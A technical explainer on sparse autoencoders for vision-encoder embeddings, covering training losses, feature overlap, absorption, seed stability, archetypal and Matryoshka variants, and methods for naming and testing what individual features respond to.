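Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count doesn't change when an activation falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 penalty does provide one, but it also makes activations too small. Suppose b is zero and an embedding equals one feature's direction, with length 1. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature gets an activation of 0.9 instead of 1. Training could also reduce the penalty by making the directions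 longer and the activations smaller, so implementations usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

Two numbers summarize a trained SAE. The normalised reconstruction error compares its errors with those from always guessing the average embedding x̄:

error = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖².

It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than using the average embedding every time. Subtracting it from 1 gives R², the share of the variance that the SAE reconstructs. The other number, L0, is the average number of active features per embedding. There is a trade-off between low error and low L0, since more active features make accurate reconstruction easier. Stevens and colleagues train with the L1 penalty and use L0 to choose among the trained SAEs.

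### What happens when directions overlap

A small example shows how an SAE can miss a feature that is present. Take three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). An embedding contains the first feature at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.5, so

x = d₁ + 0.5d₂ = (0.75, 0.433).

If the encoder only takes dot products with the same three directions, the scores are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, and ReLU changes the last one to 0. The second feature's score is 0, so the encoder misses it. The decoder returns (0.75, 0), and the squared error is 0.433² = 0.1875, a quarter of the embedding's squared length of 0.75.

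This happens because the directions overlap. Since d₁ · d₂ = −0.5, the first feature adds −0.5 to the second feature's score, which cancels the 0.5 that the second feature contributes. If the directions were perpendicular, the scores would be correct.

A real SAE learns w_i separately from d_i, which helps. If only the first two features ever occurred together, w₂ = (0, 1.155) would give the right answer, 0.5. But to handle every pair, w₂ would have to be perpendicular to both d₁ and d₃, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. A slower method that tried every pair of directions would find the right weights, because no other combination of at most two directions with positive weights produces this x. So the embedding contains the information, but a single-layer encoder can't always recover it.

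Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a classical condition for when such a search must succeed. If μ is the largest overlap |d_i · d_j| in the dictionary and k directions are active, the condition is

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

For k = 2 the limit is 1/3, which the example exceeds with an overlap of 0.5. If negative weights were allowed, x would also equal 0.5d₁ − 0.5d₃, giving two equally short descriptions. For k = 8 the limit falls to 1/15. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE may still do well when its directions overlap more than the limit, though this isn't guaranteed.

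### Setting the number of active features

With an L1 penalty, the user has to try several values of λ to get a desired L0. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, which removes the pressure that shrinks activations. Its encoder computes all the scores, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so the user sets the number of active features directly. This can't correct for overlap, because with k = 2 the encoder in the example would still give the second feature a score of 0.

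TopK gives every embedding the same number of features, although a patch of clear sky needs fewer than a patch of a crowded market stall. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With k = 8 and 1,000 patches, it keeps the 8,000 largest activations across the batch, so the sky patch might get two features and the stall patch twenty. JumpReLU, another common variant, learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

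### Dead features

Some features never activate on any image, and researchers call them dead. Once a feature's activation is zero on every embedding, small changes to its weights don't change the reconstruction, so training provides no gradient that could reactivate it.

Dead features were a serious problem in early work on images. An SAE trained on CLIP embeddings in 2024 had 163,840 features, but about 105,000 of them, or 64 per cent, were dead, which left about 59,000 working directions. More recent results look better. On DINOv2, Fel and colleagues report dead-feature scores of 0.00 for the ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU versions and 0.02 for their own. However, those dictionaries had only 2,000 directions, and a smaller dictionary leaves fewer directions unused.

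### Splitting, absorption and the search for hierarchies

A larger dictionary can split a smaller one's features into more specific ones, as well as add new features. For example, a small dictionary may have one feature for birds, while a larger one has separate features for chickens, owls and gulls. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can come with absorption, in which the general feature stops activating on images where a specific one activates instead.

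Sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose a unit vector b represents "bird" and a perpendicular unit vector c represents whatever distinguishes chickens from other birds, so a chicken's embedding is b + c. Rebuilding that embedding from both directions takes a total activation of 2. A single merged direction, (b + c)/√2, rebuilds it with an activation of about 1.41 and uses one active feature instead of two. Training may therefore produce a chicken feature that already includes "bird", while the bird feature stays at zero on chickens. Searching a collection for birds with the bird feature would then miss the chickens.

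Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, push the dictionary to learn general features first. One version puts the directions in order and adds up the reconstruction errors for several dictionary sizes m:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m uses only the first m directions. If the first hundred directions must reconstruct every image by themselves, "bird" is more useful among them than "gull", and later directions can add the detail. Another version nests the number of active features instead, so that the few strongest activations must already give a good reconstruction.

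In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE features form sensible hierarchies. They trained six kinds of SAE on web photographs encoded by CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal language model Gemma 4. For all but one kind, they built the hierarchy after training, using activations on 500,000 images. One feature counted as the parent of another if it was usually active when the other was. They then evaluated the hierarchies on another 500,000 images.

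Most of the hierarchies were shallow. On CLIP embeddings, ordinary TopK produced one with about 2,120 features, of which only 80 were at depth three or more. Nesting the dictionary sizes produced two features that deep, while nesting the number of active features produced 1,147. One design fixed a two-level tree from the start. Its parent and child features reliably activated together, but the children were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning.

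Absorption remained a problem throughout. Matryoshka training reduced the cases in which a parent feature was completely missing, but Grandien and colleagues also found partial absorption, where both parent and child were active but a stronger child tended to weaken the parent. The same trends appeared with all three encoders, so they attribute the problem more to how the SAEs were trained than to the embeddings. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent hierarchies might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

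Some groupings did make sense. One hierarchy had birds at the top and chickens below, with roosters, hens and eggs below those. It also put angels with the birds, probably because of their wings. Another grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool", which Grandien and colleagues attribute to CLIP's training on captions. Their automatic scores don't measure how many of the groupings people would accept. For example, a feature counts as more specific if the encoder gives its images similar embeddings, even though a person might not find those images similar. They recommend using the scores alongside human inspection.

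### Different seeds, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and changing the seed can greatly change which features the SAE learns. This would be unlikely if the SAE recovered a fixed set of features belonging to the encoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the space, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

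SAEs for image encoders have the same problem. Fel and colleagues trained each method on DINOv2 four times, matched the directions from different runs one to one as closely as possible, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. The table gives their results for dictionaries of 2,000 directions. Convex NMF is an older method that builds directions from averages of the data. Coherence measures the overlap between directions. Stable rank is the sum of the dictionary's squared singular values divided by the largest of them, so a low value means that a few dimensions dominate.

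| Method | Variance rebuilt | Agreement across seeds | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.560 | 128.0 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

TopK reconstructs more of the variance than the L1 version, but its features agree less across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the same difference in stability on language models, even at equal sparsity. An average of 0.542 could mean that half the features match perfectly and the other half not at all, which is roughly how Fel and colleagues interpret it, or that every feature returns in an altered form.

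Their remedy was the archetypal SAE in the last row. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, including in parts of the space that contain no embeddings. An archetypal SAE builds every direction as a weighted average of real embeddings, with positive weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. With only two embeddings, (2, 0) and (0, 2), the hull is the line segment between them, so a direction can be (1, 1) but not (−1, 3).

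Averaging over hundreds of millions of embeddings would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first used k-means to reduce them to 32,000 centres. The relaxed version also lets each direction move slightly outside the hull:

D = WC + Λ.

C contains the centres, each row of W contains the weights for one direction, and Λ is a correction of limited size. Only W and Λ change during training. Agreement across seeds rose from 0.542 to 0.927, while the share of variance reconstructed fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

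Part of this gain may come from the setup. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the k-means centres, so runs that share centres also start from the same directions. High agreement makes it easier for two people to discuss the same dictionary, but it doesn't show that the directions match the way the encoder represents images.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 with different seeds. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but relatively few features were near that average. Many had a match in almost every SAE, and a smaller group had one in almost none.

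The unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction. Removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But they weren't random noise, because the space they spanned together was similar from run to run. Many different sets of axes can span the same space, and each SAE seemed to learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A team exploring an image collection could use the same approach to decide which features to show, but it would first need to check that SAE features from DINOv2 or CLIP behave like those from GPT-2.

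### One embedding per image or one per patch

The equations are the same for image embeddings and patch embeddings, but there are far more patch embeddings. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images provide one image embedding each. With 14 × 14 patches per image, they also provide about 250 million patch embeddings. At 768 numbers per embedding and two bytes per number, the image embeddings take up about 2 gigabytes and the patch embeddings about 385 gigabytes. The extra data helps train a large dictionary, but patches from the same photograph are often alike, so 196 of them don't contain 196 times as much information as one.

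Each photograph has only a short list of image features, which makes filtering easy. Patch features can pick out small things, such as an ear or the edge of a petal, but describing a whole image with them means combining about 2,088 activations, eight for each of 261 vectors. Stevens and colleagues let the user mark some patches. They then add up each feature's activations over those patches and show the strongest features.

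Training on patches alone can also miss information. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel and colleagues) studied DINOv2 using the class token and registers as well as the patches. Hundreds of features activated only on the registers, which don't correspond to any patch, and responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. Only one feature was specific to the class token, and it was active there in every image, so it seems to mark the token itself.

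Heatmaps can also be misleading. Some DINOv2 features activate everywhere except on an object, yet stop activating when the object is removed. From its heatmap, such a feature would seem to detect background, but it depends on the object being present.

### A dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* builds its dictionary with several of these methods. Fel and colleagues encoded 1.4 million ImageNet images, including altered copies, with DINOv2. They used the archetypal method to keep the directions stable, with 128,000 k-means centres in place of the full data. BatchTopK limited the SAE to an average of eight active features per token. After 50 passes through the data, the SAE reconstructed more than 88 per cent of the variance. Anyone can view the results on DinoVision, an interactive website.

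By this measure, eight activations therefore recover most of what an embedding's 768 numbers contain. But the measure gives the most weight to common or strong patterns, so a rare pattern could be almost entirely in the missing 12 per cent. This matters to anyone searching for something unusual.

Fel and colleagues then checked whether the dictionary fits the linear representation hypothesis, under which activations should be sparse and directions nearly perpendicular. They compared the dictionary's directions with random ones and with a set spread as evenly as possible. Training had moved the directions away from an even spread. Most pairs overlapped little, but some directions formed tight clusters. Others were almost exactly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. Since activations can't be negative, an SAE needs two entries for the two ends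 of such a scale, and a search for high cosine similarity alone would miss the relationship between them.

Three features were also not sparse. They were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Features that often appeared together did not have especially similar directions. The correlation between joint activation and similarity of direction was only 0.28.

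Further evidence came from the embeddings themselves, without the dictionary. Within one photograph, a few PCA components explained most of the differences between patches, and the embeddings changed smoothly across the picture. Position accounts for part of this smoothness, but the embeddings still changed smoothly after Fel and colleagues removed positional information. One would not expect both patterns from a random mixture of unrelated directions.

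The clustering in the dictionary is harder to interpret, because the method can produce some of it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE that minimizes squared error puts more directions where the embeddings vary most. The archetypal constraint can also increase the clustering. In the table above, changing from TopK to the relaxed archetypal SAE raised the coherence from 0.728 to 0.973 and reduced the stable rank from 141.6 to 5.9, although both dictionaries describe the same encoder. Even TopK's coherence of 0.728 is far above the 0 that perpendicular directions would have, so DINOv2's features probably do overlap substantially, but we can't tell by how much from the archetypal dictionary.

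### Landmarks in place of directions: the Minkowski proposal

To account for these findings, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. Its basic units are points in the embedding space, called archetypes, which belong to groups called tiles. One tile might cover kinds of animal and another might cover position in the image. Each embedding is a sum over a small set S of active tiles, and each of those tiles contributes a weighted average of its archetypes:

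x = Σ_{t∈S} Σ_{j∈t} z_j a_j.

The weights z_j are never negative and add up to 1 within each active tile. The name comes from the Minkowski sum of two shapes, which contains every point made by adding a point of one shape to a point of the other.

For example, suppose the animal tile has the archetypes rabbit (4, 0) and fox (2, 0), and the position tile has left (0, 1) and right (0, 3). A rabbit in the middle of the picture is the rabbit archetype plus half of left and half of right, which gives (4, 2). All the possible embeddings fill a rectangle that runs from 2 to 4 horizontally and from 1 to 3 vertically. No valid embedding lies further in the rabbit direction than the rabbit archetype, so a point such as (8, 2) is not valid, whereas under the linear hypothesis it would mean "more rabbit". This limit could explain why amplifying a feature to change a model's behaviour often stops working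 beyond a certain strength.

The transformer architecture makes the idea plausible. An attention head, which mixes information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. A layer adds up the outputs of several heads, so the total lies in a Minkowski sum of the hulls. But this result covers only attention, and each transformer block also has a nonlinear feed-forward network.

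The experiments give weaker support. On a straight line between two patch embeddings, most points were far from any real embedding, but a path that moved from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to the data. Any curved arrangement would give this result, and a path made of real embeddings can hardly stray far from them. In another test, about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patches as well as the SAE did, but those archetypes fit a single image, while the SAE uses the same dictionary for every image. The archetypes' weights also formed groups that were active together, as separate tiles would. Fel and colleagues describe their results as compatible evidence rather than proof, since other geometries could produce the same results.

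If the hypothesis is right, we can't identify the tiles with certainty from one layer's embeddings. In the example, the rectangle's horizontal side has length 2. One animal tile could produce that side, but so could two tiles that each contribute a side of length 1, and the full set of embeddings would be identical in both cases. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers, where the separate contributions may still be visible.

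### When a concept is a curve or a surface

Some concepts vary continuously and don't fit a single direction. Hue, for example, goes from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red. If an encoder arranged hues in a circle, an SAE could describe the whole circle with the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example. Positive weights on only two directions would reach just a wedge of the plane. Alternatively, the SAE could have a dozen features that each cover a narrow range of hues.

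Bhalla and colleagues call such curved shapes manifolds and give names to the ways an SAE can represent them. In capture, a small fixed group of features describes the whole shape. In tiling, different features cover different parts of it. Dilution is a mixture, in which many overlapping features are active and no small group covers the shape. Someone who looked at one feature from a tiled hue circle would see only teal objects and could miss the circle altogether. (These tiles are parts of one shape, unlike the tiles of the Minkowski hypothesis, which are separate groups of archetypes.)

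They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture worked best with about four active features. They then tested five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as days of the week, temperatures, colours and years. The SAEs preserved the shapes but showed dilution, needing many more features than the shapes had dimensions. When the concept was years, some features responded to the last digit, so they activated on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

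This may also explain why runs with different seeds find different features. If many sets of features can cover the same curve, two runs can divide it differently and both be correct. The reproducible spaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 fit this explanation.

To recover the shapes, Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that belong together. They set s_i to 1 when feature i is active and to −1 when it isn't, and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model:

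p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i).

h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. J_ij measures the direct link between features i and j after allowing for the other features. J_ij is positive when the two tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative when one excludes the other, as in tiling. A strong link of either sign suggests that the two features describe the same shape.

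In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, these links clearly separated the groups. So did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is, but the similarity of the features' directions did not. The method also found a group that no one had specified in advance, which tracked the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because features that mix several concepts blur the links.

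Their tests used a language model, so it is still unknown how common such shapes are in image embeddings. In DINOv2, patch position may be one example. By the last layers, information about a patch's position has shrunk to a two-dimensional sheet, which the dictionary describes with separate features for left, right and bottom. A browser that lists these features one at a time would hide that they belong together, and grouping features by the similarity of their directions might not bring them together either.

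## Working out what a feature responds to

The features of a sparse autoencoder are numbered directions without names. To find out what feature 1511 responds to, a person has to gather evidence and guess. Photographs that activate the feature are the easiest evidence to gather and experiments take the most effort, but each kind of evidence can mislead in a different way.

### Exemplars, from the strongest to the weakest

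To find exemplars, a program runs the SAE once over a collection of images, recording every feature's activations, and then sorts the images separately for each feature. A person looks at the top few images for a feature and tries to spot what they have in common.

The images that activate a feature usually have several things in common. Photographs of komondors, large dogs with corded white coats, all show a dog, fur and the colour white, and a feature that activates on them may respond to any of these. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that activate on nearly the same images and regions, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

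The strongest images are also a small and extreme sample. If a feature is active on 1,000 of 50,000 photographs, the top nine are only 0.9 per cent of those 1,000. All nine might show strawberries, while the photographs with half that activation show raspberries, red buttons and ladybirds. It therefore helps to include some images from the middle of the range. If they don't fit the guess, either the guess is too narrow or the feature is polysemantic.

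Images that activate a feature weakly or not at all show where it stops responding. Gu and colleagues measured how much these images help by giving a multimodal language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about a feature and asking which of two new photographs with similar embeddings activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. For DINOv3 features on a collection of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3 per cent of the time when it was given only the images that activated the feature most, with the active regions marked, and 73.0 per cent of the time when it was also given the images that activated the feature least.

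On ImageNet the same addition helped less, raising accuracy from 74.7 to 76.9 per cent. One likely reason is that the lowest-ranked image in a bird collection is still a bird, and so a near miss, whereas in ImageNet it could be a lorry. For a mixed collection, it makes more sense to look for images in which the feature is weak but which otherwise resemble the exemplars.

Exemplars also depend on the image collection they come from. If that collection is ImageNet, a feature for something outside its classes can only be shown with the closest images available. The class list therefore affects what a person sees, even if the program never uses the labels.

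### Heatmaps and where the evidence is

If the SAE works on patch embeddings, a program can colour each patch by the feature's activation. This heatmap needs no extra computation and often narrows the guess, for instance by showing that a feature is active on the komondor but not on the grass. It can't distinguish a response to the dog's whiteness from a response to its fur, because both are in the same patches. It can also highlight patches away from the thing that matters, as with the DINOv2 features that are active everywhere except on an object.

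*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) introduces a test for misplaced heatmaps and applies it to SAEs trained on CLIP. For each feature, the test takes the five images that activate it most strongly and cuts two crops from each, the second shifted one patch right and one patch down. Nearly all the patches appear in both crops with identical pixels. Only their positions in the crop and a strip of surroundings differ, so a feature that responds to something in a patch should still activate on that patch in its new position.

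The test compares the two heatmaps using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that activation has to travel to turn one map into the other. Dividing this distance by the diagonal of the shared grid gives the Contextual Dependency Score. For CLIP-B/16, the shared grid is 13 × 13 patches with a diagonal of 18.4. If all the activation is on one patch and moves four patches sideways, the score is 4/18.4 = 0.22.

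Most features scored close to zero, but the distribution had separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues set the boundary for CLIP-B/16 at 0.14, which put 7,247 of the 24,576 features, or 29 per cent, above it. In two larger CLIP models the shares were 15 and 32 per cent. The high-scoring features were active mainly on outlier tokens, which are patch embeddings of unusual length that hold information about the whole image. A bright patch in the heatmap of one of these features shows where the encoder stored the information, which may not be where the evidence is in the photograph.

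Removing the low-scoring features from CLIP-B/16 lowered a linear probe's score for outlining objects in ADE20K from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the high-scoring ones left it almost unchanged at 26.0. This supports the idea that low-scoring features carry the local information. But a stable heatmap doesn't establish what a feature responds to. Ro and colleagues point out that a feature named "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur.

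### Attribution when there is no class to explain

An SAE trained on image embeddings gives each feature one activation for the whole picture and no heatmap. Attribution methods can produce a heatmap by estimating how much each pixel contributed to a network's output, but that output has to be a single number. With a classifier, the user picks the score for a class such as "dog". An encoder outputs hundreds of numbers, with no obvious reason to pick any one of them.

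Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, solve this by building a single number out of the whole embedding. Let f be the encoder, x the image to explain and x̃ an altered version of it. They define

g_x(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃),

the dot product of the original embedding with the embedding of the altered image. The first factor stays fixed, so g_x falls when an alteration removes something that contributed to the original embedding. Any attribution method that is linear in the function it explains can then treat g_x as if it were a class score.

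The formula comes from a simple idea. One could attribute every coordinate of the embedding separately and add up the results, giving each coordinate a weight equal to its value. Writing a_i(f_j, x) for pixel i's share of coordinate j, the sum is

Σ_j f_j(x) a_i(f_j, x) = a_i(g_x, x).

The two sides are equal because the method is linear. For an embedding with 768 numbers, one run on g_x replaces 768 separate runs.

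With many attribution methods, the pixels' shares add up to the output minus a constant. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the label-free shares then add up to ‖f(x)‖², the squared length of the embedding, minus a constant. Take an image with two pixels, x = (1, 2), and an encoder that outputs the first pixel and the sum of both, so f(x) = (1, 3). Then

g_x(x̃) = x̃₁ + 3(x̃₁ + x̃₂) = 4x̃₁ + 3x̃₂.

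Compared with a black image, the first pixel gets 4 × 1 = 4 and the second gets 3 × 2 = 6. The total is 10, which equals 1² + 3².

To check the scores without labels, Crabbé and van der Schaar masked the highest-scoring inputs and measured how far the embedding moved. They tested three small networks, one each for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. Masking just a few of the highest-scoring inputs moved the embedding sharply, and much further than masking random ones. This confirms that the high-scoring inputs affect the embedding, but not that a person would understand why.

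They also compared four encoders for handwritten digits. Three learned without labels, by copying, cleaning or completing images, and the fourth was a classifier trained with labels. The correlations between their pixel maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, and the classifier's maps differed from the other three encoders' maps about as much as those differed from each other.

#### Maps for single features

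An SAE feature's activation is already a single number, so a user can attribute it without the dot product. But maps for individual features can be hard to read. Crabbé and van der Schaar studied networks designed so that each number in the embedding follows one property, such as a shape's position or size. The maps for single numbers were still confusing. One number's map highlighted the inside of a square in one picture and the edges of the square in another. Training the networks more strongly to separate the properties didn't reliably make the maps more distinct.

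Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that different properties can depend on the same pixels. For example, the edges of a square show both its position and its size. Two features can therefore have the same map but different meanings, like the two pattern features that Gu and colleagues describe.

#### Related methods

Shortly before, *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a method that needs no gradients. The method compares an image's embedding with those of partly masked copies and estimates how uncertain the resulting explanation is.

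*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) objects to the dot-product approach because similarity to an image's own embedding gives credit for everything in the picture at once, so it may mean little to a person. It proposes instead finding the pixels that make the image resemble a chosen set of images more than a contrasting set. With strawberries as the first set and raspberries as the second, the map would highlight whatever separates the two. The result is clearer, but someone has to choose the sets, which introduces a human category. With CLIP, text can replace the sets of images.

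### Making an image to match a direction

Exemplars are limited to existing photographs, but a program can also create a picture for a feature by changing pixels until the encoder's output points in the feature's direction. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen did this using a DINOv3 model with 384-dimensional embeddings and an SAE with 12,288 features.

Every step from pixels to embedding is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the target direction. In gradient ascent, the program repeatedly uses this calculation to adjust the pixels slightly and raise the similarity. Without added constraints, this tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that have high similarity but don't resemble anything recognizable.

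Jensen used several restraints to keep the pictures readable. The main one is to crop and distort the picture at random while optimizing it, in the same ways as DINOv3's training did, so that the match has to survive these changes. Jensen also penalized total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Together these give an objective of roughly

average over distortions T of cos(f(T(I)), d) − λ · TV(I),

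where I is the image, d is the feature's direction, TV is the total variation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Finally, an untrained transformer produces the pixels, because the structure of such a network makes some kinds of noise harder to produce.

To find out how far to trust the results, Jensen first used the embeddings of real photographs as targets. The picture generated from an alpine scene's embedding showed mountains, snow and a lake. But the generated pictures had stronger colours and more contrast than the originals, and contained misplaced or duplicated objects. Repeated runs also gave different pictures, because many images share nearly the same embedding. Anyone interpreting a synthetic picture of an unknown feature has to allow for these distortions and variations. Jensen compared some of the pictures with the four ImageNet photographs that most activated the same feature.

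Another check would be to run each picture back through the SAE and measure how strongly it activates the feature. The SAE's encoder and decoder vectors differ, so a picture could match the decoder's direction well but activate the feature less strongly than some ordinary photographs do.

Adding two directions can produce unexpected pictures. "Corn kernels" plus "triumphal arch" gave an arch made of corn, but "corn kernels" plus "screws" gave screws lying on top of corn. A viewer can't tell from the pictures of the separate features which kind of combination to expect.

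### Matching directions to words

Nobody can study 12,288 features by hand, so researchers try to automate the naming. With CLIP, whose text and image embeddings share a space, a program can compare each feature's direction d_i with the text embedding t(v) of every word v on a list and pick the best match:

name(i) = argmax_v cos(d_i, t(v)).

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, found that naming a feature by its closest word works for general features but fails for specific ones. They use a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's patch embeddings. One of its later directions may represent only the difference between a sailboat and other boats, and the word closest to that difference alone may be the wrong one.

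Suppose the "boat" direction is (1, 0) and its more specific child is (0, 1). The word "sailboat" has the text embedding (0.71, 0.71), and "curtain" has (0, 1). The child's cosine is 1 with "curtain" and 0.71 with "sailboat", so the program names it "curtain". Wittenmayer and colleagues add the parent's direction and the decoder's offset to the child's direction before matching. Without the offset, the sum is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 1 with "sailboat" and 0.71 with "curtain".

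The program's names for features were closer to annotators' one- or two-word descriptions than randomly drawn names were, though this is a weak test.

### A failed match with ImageNet's class names

The matching can also fail altogether. The researcher who trained the CLIP SAE with 163,840 features in 2024 tried to name its features with ImageNet's class names. He mapped each feature's encoder direction into CLIP's shared image-text space, compared it with the text "A photo of a …" for each of the 1,000 classes, and turned the similarities into probabilities. The most probable classes didn't usefully explain the features. Using the decoder's directions didn't help either, with or without shifting them by the decoder's offset.

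He spent less than a day on it and didn't establish the cause, so this isn't strong evidence against matching in general. The list of names may be part of the problem. It includes 118 kinds of dog but has no entry for "striped", "blurred" or "seen from above", and many of the SAE's dog features responded to a mixture of breeds.

Naming features from a fixed word list brings labels back into the method, even if the encoder and SAE were trained without them, because a feature can only be given a name on the list. If a browser takes its names from ImageNet's classes, for example, every name will be a class, so the number of classes among the names is little evidence of what the encoder learned. The formula also returns a best match for every direction, even a meaningless one. A longer list reduces the first problem, and showing the cosine beside each name would at least expose the weak matches.

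### Naming by captions and contrast

DINOv2 and DINOv3 have no text encoder, so a program has to go through images to name their features. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called FALCON and applied it to single coordinates of the embedding. The same steps would also work for SAE features.

FALCON first collects the images on which a feature is strongly active and uses Grad-CAM, a gradient-based attribution method, to crop each one to the region responsible. For each crop, CLIP finds the five closest captions in LAION-400m, a collection of about 400 million captions from the web. FALCON then scores every noun, verb and adjective in the captions:

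score(w) = (1/n) Σ_q max_p C_qp(w).

Here n is the number of crops. C_qp(w) is the similarity between crop q and its caption p if the caption contains the word w, and 0 otherwise. If "shaggy" appears in captions for three of four crops, with best similarities of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.28, its score is 0.90/4 = 0.225.

The highest-scoring words may describe the images without describing the feature. For a feature that responded to komondors, the words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). FALCON therefore also looks for images on which the feature is weak but the rest of the embedding is close to the average for images on which the feature is strong. It finds words for these images too, and discards any that appear in both sets. This removed "dog" and the top-scoring word, "white", leaving "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

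Kalibhat and colleagues could apply FALCON to only about a fifth of the coordinates, because they required more than ten strongly activating images for each. Even among these, some had no visible theme. One coordinate of an early DINO model was active on both mushrooms and underwater corals. The images that also activated a second coordinate were all morel mushrooms, while those that also activated a third were all coral reefs. The superposition hypothesis would predict this mixing, which explains the appeal of SAE directions. Because FALCON covers only some coordinates, its good results, such as annotators judging 84 per cent of its words relevant, apply to a favourable selection of features. When *CoSy* (2024) tested the method on a ResNet-18, it worked only on layers 2 to 4.

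FALCON needs no class labels or list of permitted answers, but it relies on captions written by people and on CLIP's ability to recognize what the crops show. For chest X-rays, Kalibhat and colleagues suggest using a medical model and radiology reports. For a new kind of microscope image, there may be no suitable captions.

### Sentences written by a vision-language model

A vision-language model can write a sentence describing the exemplars instead of choosing words from captions. The sentence is easy to read and can mention several properties at once, but it leaves things out. Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra describe 200 features of DINOv3 on bird photographs and then predict which of two new photographs activated each feature more. They compared predictions based on the sentence with predictions based directly on the exemplars.

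When the evidence was only the most strongly activating images, the sentence scored 62.9 per cent and the images themselves 63.4. When it also included weakly activating images and edited reconstructions, the sentence scored 67.1 per cent and the images 72.9, which suggests that the sentence left out more of the useful information when the evidence was better. In fine-grained collections, a feature may respond to a particular shade or spacing that is easier to recognize than to describe, and users would miss such details in a browser that shows only names.

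### Two strawberry features

All of these methods produce guesses. Jensen gives a good example of how to test one. Two of the SAE's features produced synthetic pictures of strawberries, with a single strawberry for feature 1511 and a group for feature 2314. This was weak evidence that the features respond to different numbers of strawberries, since the same procedure had duplicated objects in pictures based on real photographs.

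Jensen first removed the part that the two directions share. For directions of length 1, this means replacing d₁ with

d₁ − (d₁ · d₂) d₂,

and treating d₂ in the same way. If d₁ is (1, 0) and d₂ is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6 and d₁ becomes (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to d₂. The new pictures showed a single whole strawberry with its seeds and green top for 1511, and many strawberries, some cut open, for 2314. Several explanations still fitted. Feature 1511 might respond to a strawberry being single, large or whole, and 2314 to strawberries being numerous or small.

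To separate these, Jensen changed one property at a time and measured both activations. In the first test, Jensen shrank one strawberry from 224 pixels across to 16. Feature 1511 was strongest when the strawberry was large, and 2314 grew stronger until the strawberry had shrunk to about 30 pixels. In the second test, Jensen kept each strawberry at 125 pixels across and added more of them. Feature 2314 rose and 1511 fell, so number seemed to matter as well as size.

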